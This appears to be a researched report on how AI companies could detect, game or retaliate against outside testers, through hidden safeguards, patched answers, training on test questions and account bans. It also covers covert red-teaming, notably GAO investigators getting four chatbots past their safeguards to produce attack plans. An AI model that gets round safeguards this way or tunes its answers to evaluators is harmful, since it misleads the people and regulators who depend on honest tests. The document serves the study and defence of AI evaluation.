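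Ready (2026), a software developer who trains small models for a travel website, made a more practical complaint in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of his models, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had been triggered.

Some critics accepted the restriction but objected to its secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse this kind of help but made a serious mistake by hiding the refusal.

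Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the safeguards visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said it had chosen invisible ones because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, could be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. The concern about probing is reasonable, since attackers could reword a request until the notice stopped appearing. But honest testers also need the notice, to know when a safeguard has affected their results. Without it, someone measuring how much Fable could speed up AI research would have recorded a poor result and perhaps concluded that the model was less capable, and less worrying, than it was.

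Anthropic kept the restriction but no longer hides it, and flagged requests now get the same visible treatment as those about biology and cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic also defended the limits on national security grounds, saying it didn't want Claude to help adversaries improve their chips.

Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the original measure if Anthropic hadn't published it. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so someone sending a random mix of ordinary requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been. A specialist who asked only about training systems would encounter the measure much sooner, but she would have no normal answer from the same model for comparison.

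Anthropic aimed the measure at a topic, and there is no sign that it targeted testers. The same mechanism could be triggered by a particular account instead. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could apply such a change to a political party or a single person and withdraw it quickly. Forethought wants developers to pledge not to use hidden, conditional changes that degrade or alter answers. Outsiders would struggle to check such a pledge, but an employee who saw the company break it would have a clear reason to speak up.

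### Patched answers

Without retraining the model, a developer could also fix the answers the reporter has seen. If she sends the press office three alarming replies and asks for comment, staff could find the conversations in the log and quickly add a hidden instruction or a filter that covers those situations. When she checks before publication, the chatbot gives a good answer, and the company can truthfully say that it has dealt with the problem.

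Companies fix real faults in the same way. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in the Claude app, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. A colleague testing through the API wouldn't get the app's instructions, so he could still see the fault after it had disappeared from the reporter's app.

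The company may respond to the reporter's complaint by fixing the underlying problem or only the examples she quoted, so she has to check whether other conversations improve too. She could withhold some of her messages from the press office and write new ones about the same kind of distress in different words. If only the three quoted conversations improve, the company has done more to correct the examples in her article than to improve its product. She should also save dated copies of the original answers, because the old behaviour may be impossible to reproduce after the change.

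### Training on the questions

Training on a tester's questions takes longer to have an effect, but the developer can do it without knowing who she is. It only has to keep the prompts and decide they are useful. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American university entrance test. People who sit the SAT forget most of the questions and have few chances to pass them on, whereas a developer can store every question sent through its API.

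If test questions have leaked, a model will score higher on old questions than on new ones. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none of ten recent ones. The older problems were public, so GPT-4 had probably been trained on copies from the internet, not from usage logs. A model trained on a private test would show the same gap if the tester wrote new questions of equal difficulty.

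Contracts can forbid such training. Anthropic promises not to train Claude on the business traffic it keeps under its 30-day rule. Testers have to trust this promise because they can't inspect the training data.

Chatbot Arena gives a rough idea of how valuable such data could be. A company that runs its model through its own API receives every question Arena visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues report that a developer whose model runs on someone else's computers can request only 20% of the data involving that model. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%.

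They then trained versions of a small model on the same total amount of data, changing only how much of it came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate set of test questions drawn from the Arena, when none of its training data came from the Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it learned what Arena questions are like more than it became better in general.

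LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by another AI model, so the result is not evidence about scores on the live site. Singh and colleagues counter that the ArenaHard and live-site rankings correlate at 98.6%. A correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specially for the test, so the 112% figure is best read as evidence that the data is useful, and is a poor guide to how many places a company would climb. The experiment also doesn't establish that Google or OpenAI trained on the data they received.

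LMArena also disputes the data shares, saying open models account for 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Most of that difference comes from labelling, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from other downloadable models (29.7%), and together these make up 38.6%.

A developer can learn from repeated tests even if it never copies a question. *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), by Truong, Wang and two colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game. Each of the many tasks that people might want a model to do has a weight µ for how much it matters to the public. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer trains its model to get a high published score.

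If the evaluator always uses the same known tasks, the developer has no reason to care about the rest. The researchers prove that no fixed test of this kind can guarantee the best result for the public when the evaluator doesn't know every task. Drawing one task at random works better, because the developer has to prepare for anything it thinks might come up. The public's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

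4B × TV(µ, π)

B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on a single task. π is the developer's belief about which tasks the evaluator may choose. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far that belief is from the public's priorities. It ranges from 0 if they match to 1 if they don't overlap. A developer that knows less about the evaluator's habits has to rely more on its own, possibly broader, sense of what people need.

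A single random task makes for a very noisy score. Using k tasks cuts the variance of the score to roughly 1/k of what it was, as long as k is small compared with the number available. But every task that the developer sees also teaches it what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds, with N possible tasks, the limit on the public's loss becomes

4B × kt / (kt + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 in each quarterly test, the developer has seen 200 after a year, and the limit is 200/1,200, or 17% of its maximum. After five years it reaches 50%. If the evaluator used only 10 tasks a quarter, the limit would be about 4% of its maximum after the first year, but the random error in each score would be more than twice as large.

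These figures are upper limits and don't predict what a company would do. The formula also assumes that the developer knows every possible task and starts with a sound idea of what matters to the public. In the model, the developer learns from the tasks that the evaluator reveals after each round. A developer that runs its own API would find the tasks in its logs even if the evaluator revealed nothing.

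Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. NewsGuard can choose ten new false claims for every test, and a developer would still learn that false news stories get attention and, say, bad advice on medicines doesn't. The researchers conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task, using outside feedback. The reporter's follow-up a year later might include a teenager with a different problem, as well as new wording for the old one.

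### Earlier cases from cars, taxis and advertising

Volkswagen's software recognised the conditions of an emissions test, so anyone who ran one in a laboratory would have got misleading results. The company wanted to sell its diesel cars in the United States as clean and powerful, but they couldn't meet the pollution limits in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

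The discovery of Volkswagen's deception depended on a test that its software didn't recognise. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year after those results came out, then admitted the deception in September 2015 because regulators were refusing to approve its next year's models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars had two advantages that AI testers have to a lesser degree. First, the cheating software was inside cars that anyone could buy, and Volkswagen couldn't quickly remove it from all of them. An AI developer keeps its software on its own servers and could delete a cheating rule before an investigator arrived. Second, the researchers could compare their measurements with a legal pollution limit, but nobody has set a comparable standard for how a chatbot should answer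 an unhappy teenager.

Uber's case is closer to what a reporter might fear from a usage log, because the company picked out individual people. In March 2017, Mike Isaac of the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid officials in cities where its service was restricted or banned. Staff looked for people who kept opening and closing the app near government offices. They checked whether a user's payment card was linked to a police credit union and searched social media for the user's name. They also went to phone shops to find the numbers of cheap handsets, because officials running stings often bought them.

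Uber then showed tagged users a false version of the app, with imaginary cars or none at all. In Portland, Oregon, a city investigation later found that the company had tagged 16 officials in December 2014 and refused 29 of their ride requests. Uber wanted to keep its drivers working without being caught. It said Greyball protected against people who threatened drivers or broke its terms, and the tool was used for that too. An AI developer could likewise come to use its tools for catching scammers on outside testers.

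Dozens of employees knew about Greyball, yet it stayed secret for more than two years after the Portland operation, until current and former staff talked to Isaac and gave him documents. The officials could at least see that no car had arrived, even if they didn't know why. A reporter who received a specially chosen answer would have no such sign that something was wrong. An AI developer would also be more likely to give a critic better service than usual, whereas Uber gave officials worse service to keep them away.

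Meta changed what people could find in its public library of Facebook and Instagram advertisements without needing to identify who was searching, according to a Reuters investigation published in December 2025. Japanese officials were using the library to look for scams. Internal documents seen by Reuters show that Meta feared a rule forcing it to verify every advertiser, which would cost it money. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the suspicious advertisements that came up so that regulators, investigators and journalists wouldn't find them. Meta later adopted the method for other countries.

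Meta replied that removing scams from the library also removes them from its platforms, so users benefited too. The deletions were real, but Meta had concentrated them where its critics were looking, which made the cleaner search results a less reliable sign of what ordinary users saw. As with Greyball, outsiders learned of this from internal documents.

An AI company could use its logs in the same way, by collecting the questions testers ask most often and improving the answers to those first. The test results would be even less informative than Meta's, because deleting a scam advertisement removes it for everyone, while a corrected answer may help only people who word the question as the testers did.

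## Have companies punished people for investigating them?

Social media companies have closed investigators' accounts, sued them and searched user data to find reporters' sources. Fewer such cases are known in AI. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, closed the accounts of two people soon after they publicised faults in the generator, and both say it gave them no reason. Most of the other suspensions whose details are public look like mistakes by automatic filters. No AI developer is known to have sued someone for testing its model, or to have searched its logs for a journalist's source.

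### How to tell retaliation from rule enforcement

If the reporter publishes her article about the chatbot and teenagers and can't log in the next morning, OpenAI might be punishing her, or a filter might have reacted late to her forty messages about distress. She would see the same screen either way, so she would need other evidence to tell which happened.

A journalist whose account is suspended under a rule can ask whether the company applied that rule to other people. If thousands of users wrote similar messages and kept their accounts, the rule probably isn't the real reason for her suspension. Only the company knows everyone it has suspended, but readers who repeat her test can tell her whether they lost their accounts too.

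The ban came the day after the article. If it had been equally likely to come on any day in a six-month period, the chance of that timing would have been about 1 in 180. The ban was therefore probably connected to the article, but it may not have been retaliation. The company may have learned from the article that she had broken a rule, and a company that punishes every breach it hears about would have acted just as fast.

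A company's actions after banning an investigator can help show whether it was enforcing a rule or retaliating. If it was enforcing a rule, it can name the rule, point to the messages that broke it and let someone else review the decision. Silence is only weak evidence of retaliation, because companies that ban millions of accounts give most people very little explanation.

### Two bans at Midjourney

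Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*. In December 2023 he found that Midjourney's newest version produced near copies of film stills from short prompts, and he posted the results. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote the next day that Midjourney had revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day he posted the results.

Marcus and Southen then investigated together, and reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the single word "screencap" was enough to produce images that closely resembled frames from films. Southen opened a new account and reported more results, and Midjourney banned him again. It also banned two more accounts that he opened to finish the project, and kept the subscription fees. Southen gave VentureBeat a slightly different count, saying he had been banned three times at a cost of nearly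 $300. The first ban came within eight hours of his posting the results.

Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Longpre and colleagues quote another line from that month's terms, addressed to users whose infringement costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

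The first ban is better evidence of retaliation than the later ones, because many services try to keep out anyone they have already banned. Midjourney imposed it within hours, gave no reason, and tightened the rule afterwards. Marcus and Southen also say that other people reproduced the results within two days, and they don't mention any of them losing an account. However, Southen had deliberately made and published images that may well infringe copyright. The account also comes from him and Marcus, and doesn't include Midjourney's version of events.

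The second case involves Tim Boucher, an artist and online safety researcher in Canada, who found in January 2024 that Midjourney would produce nude images from harmless requests such as "beach party". Boucher writes in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming* that the company had no private channel for reporting such a fault. Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that users could choose between a billing email address and a public chat server with about 17 million members. Boucher published his findings online instead.

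Boucher kept his account for about two weeks. On 1 February the news site The Debrief ran an article about the fault, and he says Midjourney permanently deleted his account within 24 hours. He received no explanation and had no way to appeal.

The Midjourney case is the stronger of the two AI cases. Boucher kept his account after making the images and posting about them, and lost it only when the press took notice. Thalen then opened an account for the Daily Dot, typed similar prompts and got similar pictures, so Midjourney had removed Boucher before fixing the fault he reported. In its guidelines, the company accepted that ordinary prompts sometimes produce such images by accident and asked users to delete them.

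Boucher admits he knew that publishing might get him in trouble under Midjourney's terms. Its staff could have read the article, looked at his images and enforced a rule, but the company could easily have told him so. He asked for a refund, his data and, citing Canadian privacy law, the reason for the ban. He had heard nothing by the time The Debrief published a second article, and Midjourney didn't answer the site's questions either.

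Other cases are harder to judge. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, know of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest work, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check the timing or the reasons. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax. They compared seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Boucher's experience suggests that an official appeals process may not help the person who needs it.

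### OpenAI's warnings and its claim of hacking

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers but shows users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted the full version for its own monitoring and gave competitive reasons for hiding it. People who tried to extract the hidden text soon received emails accusing them of trying to get around safeguards and warning that they could lose access to the model. Ars Technica reported that one recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. Some users said merely using the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered a warning.

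These warnings look like rule enforcement, since they went to many people, named a policy and responded to what users typed, whether or not they published anything. But the rule protected a commercial secret and stopped outsiders from checking whether the model's summary matched its reasoning. Enforcing it made that research risky even without singling out critics.

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's complaint that the newspaper used "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use. OpenAI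 also told the court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results, a figure that a usage log could supply.

The Times called OpenAI's hacking accusation false and irrelevant. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT with the first few words or sentences of its own articles, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI didn't accuse it of breaking any anti-hacking law. In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, let the main copyright claims continue, partly because of the more than 100 pages of examples. IPWatchdog doesn't report any ruling on the hacking accusation.

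The Times had sued first, and defendants ordinarily attack the other side's evidence. But the filing matters to testers because it shows that OpenAI was prepared to describe a journalist's test prompts, in court, as a breach of its terms. The Times could afford the legal costs of answering that claim, while a freelancer might not be able to.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, was suing to stop the same plan. One of the groups was The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Tyler Johnston, who runs it, said OpenAI had demanded records of the group's contacts about the restructuring, including those with journalists and former employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they were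 coordinating with Musk. That explains questions about funding better than it explains a request for records of contacts with journalists. The subpoenas did not concern model testing, but such records could name a tester who talks to the same journalists.

### The cyber-abuse bans of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people began using AI coding agents to reverse engineer their own gadgets, that is, to work out how they operate without having the designs. Some removed advertising from smart televisions, and others revived devices their manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Anthropic's Claude then started refusing such requests, while OpenAI warned or banned some users of its Codex agent for "cyber abuse".

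OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j on 23 October, two days after he published work on his own Samsung television. He also lost access to about $500 in credit. He said he had only analysed his own device and had never used OpenAI's tools to build attacks. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

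The ban came soon after publication, as in Southen's case, but log4j was investigating Samsung and had said nothing damaging about OpenAI. Koebler suspects that large AI companies are protecting other large companies. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming.

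Gogineni's explanation fits the other cases better. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes a user who lost a four-year-old account on 12 October, and a developer who received a cyber-abuse warning on 2 November after checking the security of their own code. A filter that flags certain kinds of code would catch all three people, and none of them was testing OpenAI.

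Similar complaints had appeared on OpenAI's forum. In a post titled *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a member of a development team writes that OpenAI closed their account on 21 June 2026 after they ran security tests on their own app. OpenAI rejected the appeal and called the decision final. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user who had been building a tool that let customers export their own records asked how to do such work without triggering the filter. In the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, some users had recovered their accounts, but one had appealed twice without success and another received a rejection within 10 minutes.

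These posts are one-sided, and a real attacker could write the same thing. OpenAI's apology to log4j at least confirms that some of the bans were mistakes. As of 10 November, the company hadn't said how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore the rest.

### Why a filter can't read intent

The companies can reasonably argue that they can't tell from a prompt why someone is asking. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains that a defender who finds a possible flaw in a program may ask an AI model to exploit it, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real and worth fixing. An attacker would ask for the same thing. Adding "I am a security researcher" to the prompt doesn't help, since anyone can type it.

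The companies also make these decisions in large numbers. Anthropic (2025) reported that in the second half of 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about one for every 24 appeals. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is more than one reversal for every 10 appeals, and about 230 reversals a day.

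Most of the 11.4 million accounts could have belonged to spammers and fraudsters, who rarely appeal. The figures don't show how many belonged to researchers or how many honest users gave up. But wrongful bans are common enough to produce misleading coincidences. Suppose 420 of the 42,000 people with successful appeals (1%) had each posted publicly about their work once, at a random time during those six months. By chance, about five of them (420 × 2/181) would have lost their accounts in the two days after posting, and their bans would have looked like retaliation.

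This calculation is a reason to be careful with any single case at a company that bans people on this scale. Midjourney's bans still look suspicious, because both came within a day of publicity and the company offered no explanation. A filter's mistake also doesn't excuse what the company does afterwards, because a person who reads an appeal can look at the context, ask for evidence and give a reason. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from attackers, so their proposed safe harbor would have companies offer independent review.

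### Facebook and the New York University researchers

The best-known case of a platform closing researchers' accounts involved Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU), who studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the ads they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations of why it had shown them. Facebook published a library of political ads, but it left out much of this targeting information.

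The project was public, so Facebook could identify the researchers without searching its logs. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, it sent them a letter demanding that they stop collecting the data and delete what they had. They refused. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and the project's apps and pages. Edelson said this came hours after she told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

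Facebook said the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required the company to stop this. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Two days after the bans, an FTC official told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the order didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research.

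Facebook does better than Midjourney on part of the test, because it had a rule against automated data collection, cited that rule and gave ten months' warning. But the volunteers' browsers did the collecting, so closing the researchers' own accounts was a poor way to stop it. The ban mainly cut the team off from Facebook's official research tools. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for Facebook data also lost access. Together with the FTC's letter, this makes it hard to believe that privacy was Facebook's only reason.

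### X's lawsuits against its critics

X, formerly Twitter, sued two groups in 2023. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports claiming that hate speech was spreading on the platform and that X rarely removed it. In its July lawsuit, X accused CCDH of breaking X's terms by collecting posts automatically, and of using someone else's login to reach X data held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. One of CCDH's own reports had named the collection tool it used, which gave X some of its evidence.

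X sought compensation for lost advertising, which it put at tens of millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He pointed out that the losses came from advertisers' reaction to the reports and had little to do with how CCDH had collected the posts. X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have raised the question of whether the reports were true. X appealed the dismissal.

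The other lawsuit is closer to what an AI tester might face, because X used its own logs. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published screenshots of big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers left X. X looked up the account behind the screenshots and publicly described its activity. X said that the account followed only extremists and large brands, and that its user had refreshed the page so often that the account saw 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user. X also said that, for some of the brands, only Media Matters had seen the advertisements beside those posts.

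Knowing how rare the pairings were would have helped readers of the original article, and X was entitled to tell them. Media Matters replied that the ads had appeared where X had promised they wouldn't. X then based a lawsuit in Texas on the same log entries, and a judge there refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. Media Matters had laid off staff that May and blamed the cost of its legal battles.

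An AI developer could do the same to the reporter by announcing, perhaps truthfully, that she had sent forty messages, that only three of the answers were alarming, and that no real teenager had ever typed those words. She can prepare by publishing the number of messages she sent and how she chose the ones she quotes, so that her readers already know what the developer's log contains.

### ByteDance's search for a leak

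In 2022, employees of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used the app's data to look for journalists' sources. ByteDance's internal auditors wanted to know who was leaking internal recordings and documents to reporters. They obtained the IP addresses of reporters' TikTok accounts and compared the reporters' approximate locations with those of ByteDance employees, hoping to find a reporter and an employee in the same place.

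Forbes reported in October 2022 that a ByteDance team had planned to track particular Americans through TikTok. TikTok denied it and said it had never used the app to target journalists. Two months later, after an investigation by an outside law firm, ByteDance admitted that its staff had accessed the data of reporters, including Emily Baker-White of Forbes and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, and of a small number of people connected to them. The staff were trying to find a leaker but failed. ByteDance called the access misconduct and said it had fired four employees, two in China and two in the United States.

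ByteDance's staff found Criddle's account even though it was in the name of her cat, Buffy, and didn't mention her job. She had used it on her personal phone, so the location data covered her private life as well as her work.

In this case, the company neither banned nor threatened the reporters. They learned of the search because other people leaked documents about it and the company investigated. Running the test for retaliation on their own accounts would have shown nothing wrong.

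| Form of retaliation | In AI | On other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts after publicity | Midjourney, 2023 and 2024 (probable) | Facebook, 2021 |
| Threatening to withdraw access | OpenAI's o1 warnings, 2024, under a rule for all users | No separate case here; Facebook demanded that NYU stop in 2020 |
| Legal action | OpenAI's subpoenas to critics, 2025; no known lawsuit over testing | X against CCDH and Media Matters, 2023 |
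| Using logs to discredit a test | OpenAI's count of the Times's attempts, 2024, if it came from logs | X against Media Matters, 2023 |
| Searching user data for sources | No known case | ByteDance, 2022 |

### Does fear change what people study?

When companies punish a few investigators, others may drop their plans without telling anyone. This chilling effect is hard to measure because studies that never start leave no record.

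The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers in September 2023, two months after X sued CCDH. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. But X had also replaced free research access to its data that year with prices that few universities could afford. The survey doesn't show how many projects stopped because of fear and how many because of the price, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

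In a 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Their actual behavior may differ from their answers.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Traffic fell by about 20%. The readers hadn't broken any rule and Wikipedia hadn't threatened them, so knowing that somebody might be keeping a record seems to have been enough to deter them. But they feared a government, and a tester who fears losing an account may react less strongly.

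Some projects have ended after a direct threat. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, used volunteers' browsers to study which pictures Instagram promoted. It stopped in July 2021 after Facebook, which owns Instagram, accused it of breaking the terms of service and hinted at further action. The group said it couldn't risk a legal fight with a company that large.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal conversations, and statements from individuals add a little evidence. Boucher writes that he has stopped this kind of work on Midjourney and is extremely reluctant to do it elsewhere. He won't open a second account to check whether Midjourney has fixed the fault, because he fears that getting around the suspension could be illegal.

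Security researchers can also download a model and run it on their own computers. Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, told Begeek that inconsistent refusals are pushing serious researchers towards open models such as the Chinese GLM. Matt Brown, who tests devices for security flaws, is buying hardware for the same reason, and VPNLab.io reports that he has already used GLM to find hidden commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. This works for Brown because he is studying the gas monitor, but the reporter is studying ChatGPT itself, which she can't download.

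## How do testers work under cover, and what does it cost them?

Covert testers usually open ordinary accounts and behave like customers. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US congressional watchdog, posed as members of the public and got four chatbots to help plan attacks. One company suspended their account, but only after the test ended. GAO saw what a customer could get, but it could only guess at some of the causes of what it saw, and nobody else can easily repeat the test.

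### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO had long experience of testing federal agencies without warning. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team, set up in 2005, that ran covert "red team" tests at the request of Congress. GAO doesn't usually test private companies' products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), but Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The developers didn't know the tests were taking place.

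According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 based on usage statistics. It then randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D. GAO tested each chatbot once, two on a bombing meant to kill many people and two on an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage.

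According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and personas designed to look like ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid to upgrade their Claude, Gemini and Grok accounts because they needed higher usage limits.

GAO's investigators began with prompts from academic studies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and all four chatbots resisted them. They then improvised, basing each new message on the last answer, and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO hasn't published the techniques or the prompts. If it had kept to the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that all four chatbots passed.

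GAO decided in advance to end each test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every test took less than 12 hours. Investigators then showed the results to a bomb squad commander and to an official at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and checked whether the suggested materials were on sale. They didn't build anything, and GAO says it couldn't verify every step. Brinsa notes that some of the information was wrong, including a date on which a convention centre had no event.

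### What happened to the accounts

Each chatbot GAO tested refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. One company suspended the account after testing had finished. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or technical faults caused the deletions.

None of this suggests that a company had recognised GAO, since any customer who sent the same messages might have lost the account. But the late reactions would have been a serious problem for a tester who relied on the chat window to keep her evidence, because part of it disappeared overnight.

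GAO gave up its cover before publication by interviewing officials from all four companies, and it printed their replies. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that did not meet its current policy. Neither Brinsa nor FedScoop says whether the companies worked from their own logs or from GAO's transcripts, but a company could use either to find the covert account.

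OpenAI's count and GAO's finding are compatible. Three bad answers in 325 is less than 1%, but someone planning an attack needs only a few useful answers. If each answer had an independent 3-in-325 chance of being bad, a user would have a 50% chance of getting at least one after about 75 prompts. An investigator who adapts to each reply could get one sooner.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Anthropic wrote that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail, and acknowledged that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. OpenAI restated its rule that a model should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent.

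SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that the output came from paid accounts in the United States, for which it has separate moderation policies. Brinsa adds that the company regards these accounts as lower risk. So at least one developer openly varies its safeguards by type of account. These policies apply to all such customers, not just testers, but GAO's result for Grok may not apply to someone using a free account or an account outside the United States.

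Anthropic also objected to the comparison between the models. GAO tested each chatbot only once, in only one of the two scenarios, so its design couldn't support a ranking. That is a good reason to label the chatbots Platforms A to D in the published results, but the only reason FedScoop reports is safety, which Kevin Walsh of GAO cited in general terms for withholding the prompts and attack details.

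NewsGuard leaves out chatbots' names for a different reason. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it reports their results together because every major chatbot repeats false claims, and individual scores would draw too much attention to the worst one.

That argument is weaker when the differences are large. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested chatbots against the types of harm covered by a proposed Canadian law and named the companies. Their attempts to get harmful content succeeded in 62% of runs on the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, but in 2% of 60 runs on the API for Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. Without the names, a parent or regulator would not have learned which companies' models produced harmful content more often, which is the most useful finding.

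### A known tester with hidden accounts

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models and the services that run them, tells providers that it tests them but doesn't reveal all of its accounts. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it measures speed by sending the same prompts to each endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a model) every six hours and averaging the results over five days.

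Customers use these rankings to choose a provider, so providers have a reason to run the benchmark's requests faster than everyone else's. A server normally handles many requests together in a batch. A provider could, for example, put Artificial Analysis's requests into smaller batches, which would finish sooner but cost more to run.

Artificial Analysis uses anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and API keys that providers supply for benchmarking. When its main account for a provider isn't anonymous, it also registers an anonymous one and checks whether the performance matches.

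Its integrity terms require providers to treat its traffic like any ordinary developer's. A provider must not identify the traffic and then serve it differently, whether it does so by:

- the account or API key
- the IP address
- the request headers, which are technical details sent with each request
- the payload, meaning the content of the request
- traffic patterns, such as regular timing

A provider breaks the rule only if it both identifies testers and treats them differently. A provider that issued a special key knows who is using it, but it complies as long as it doesn't change the service.

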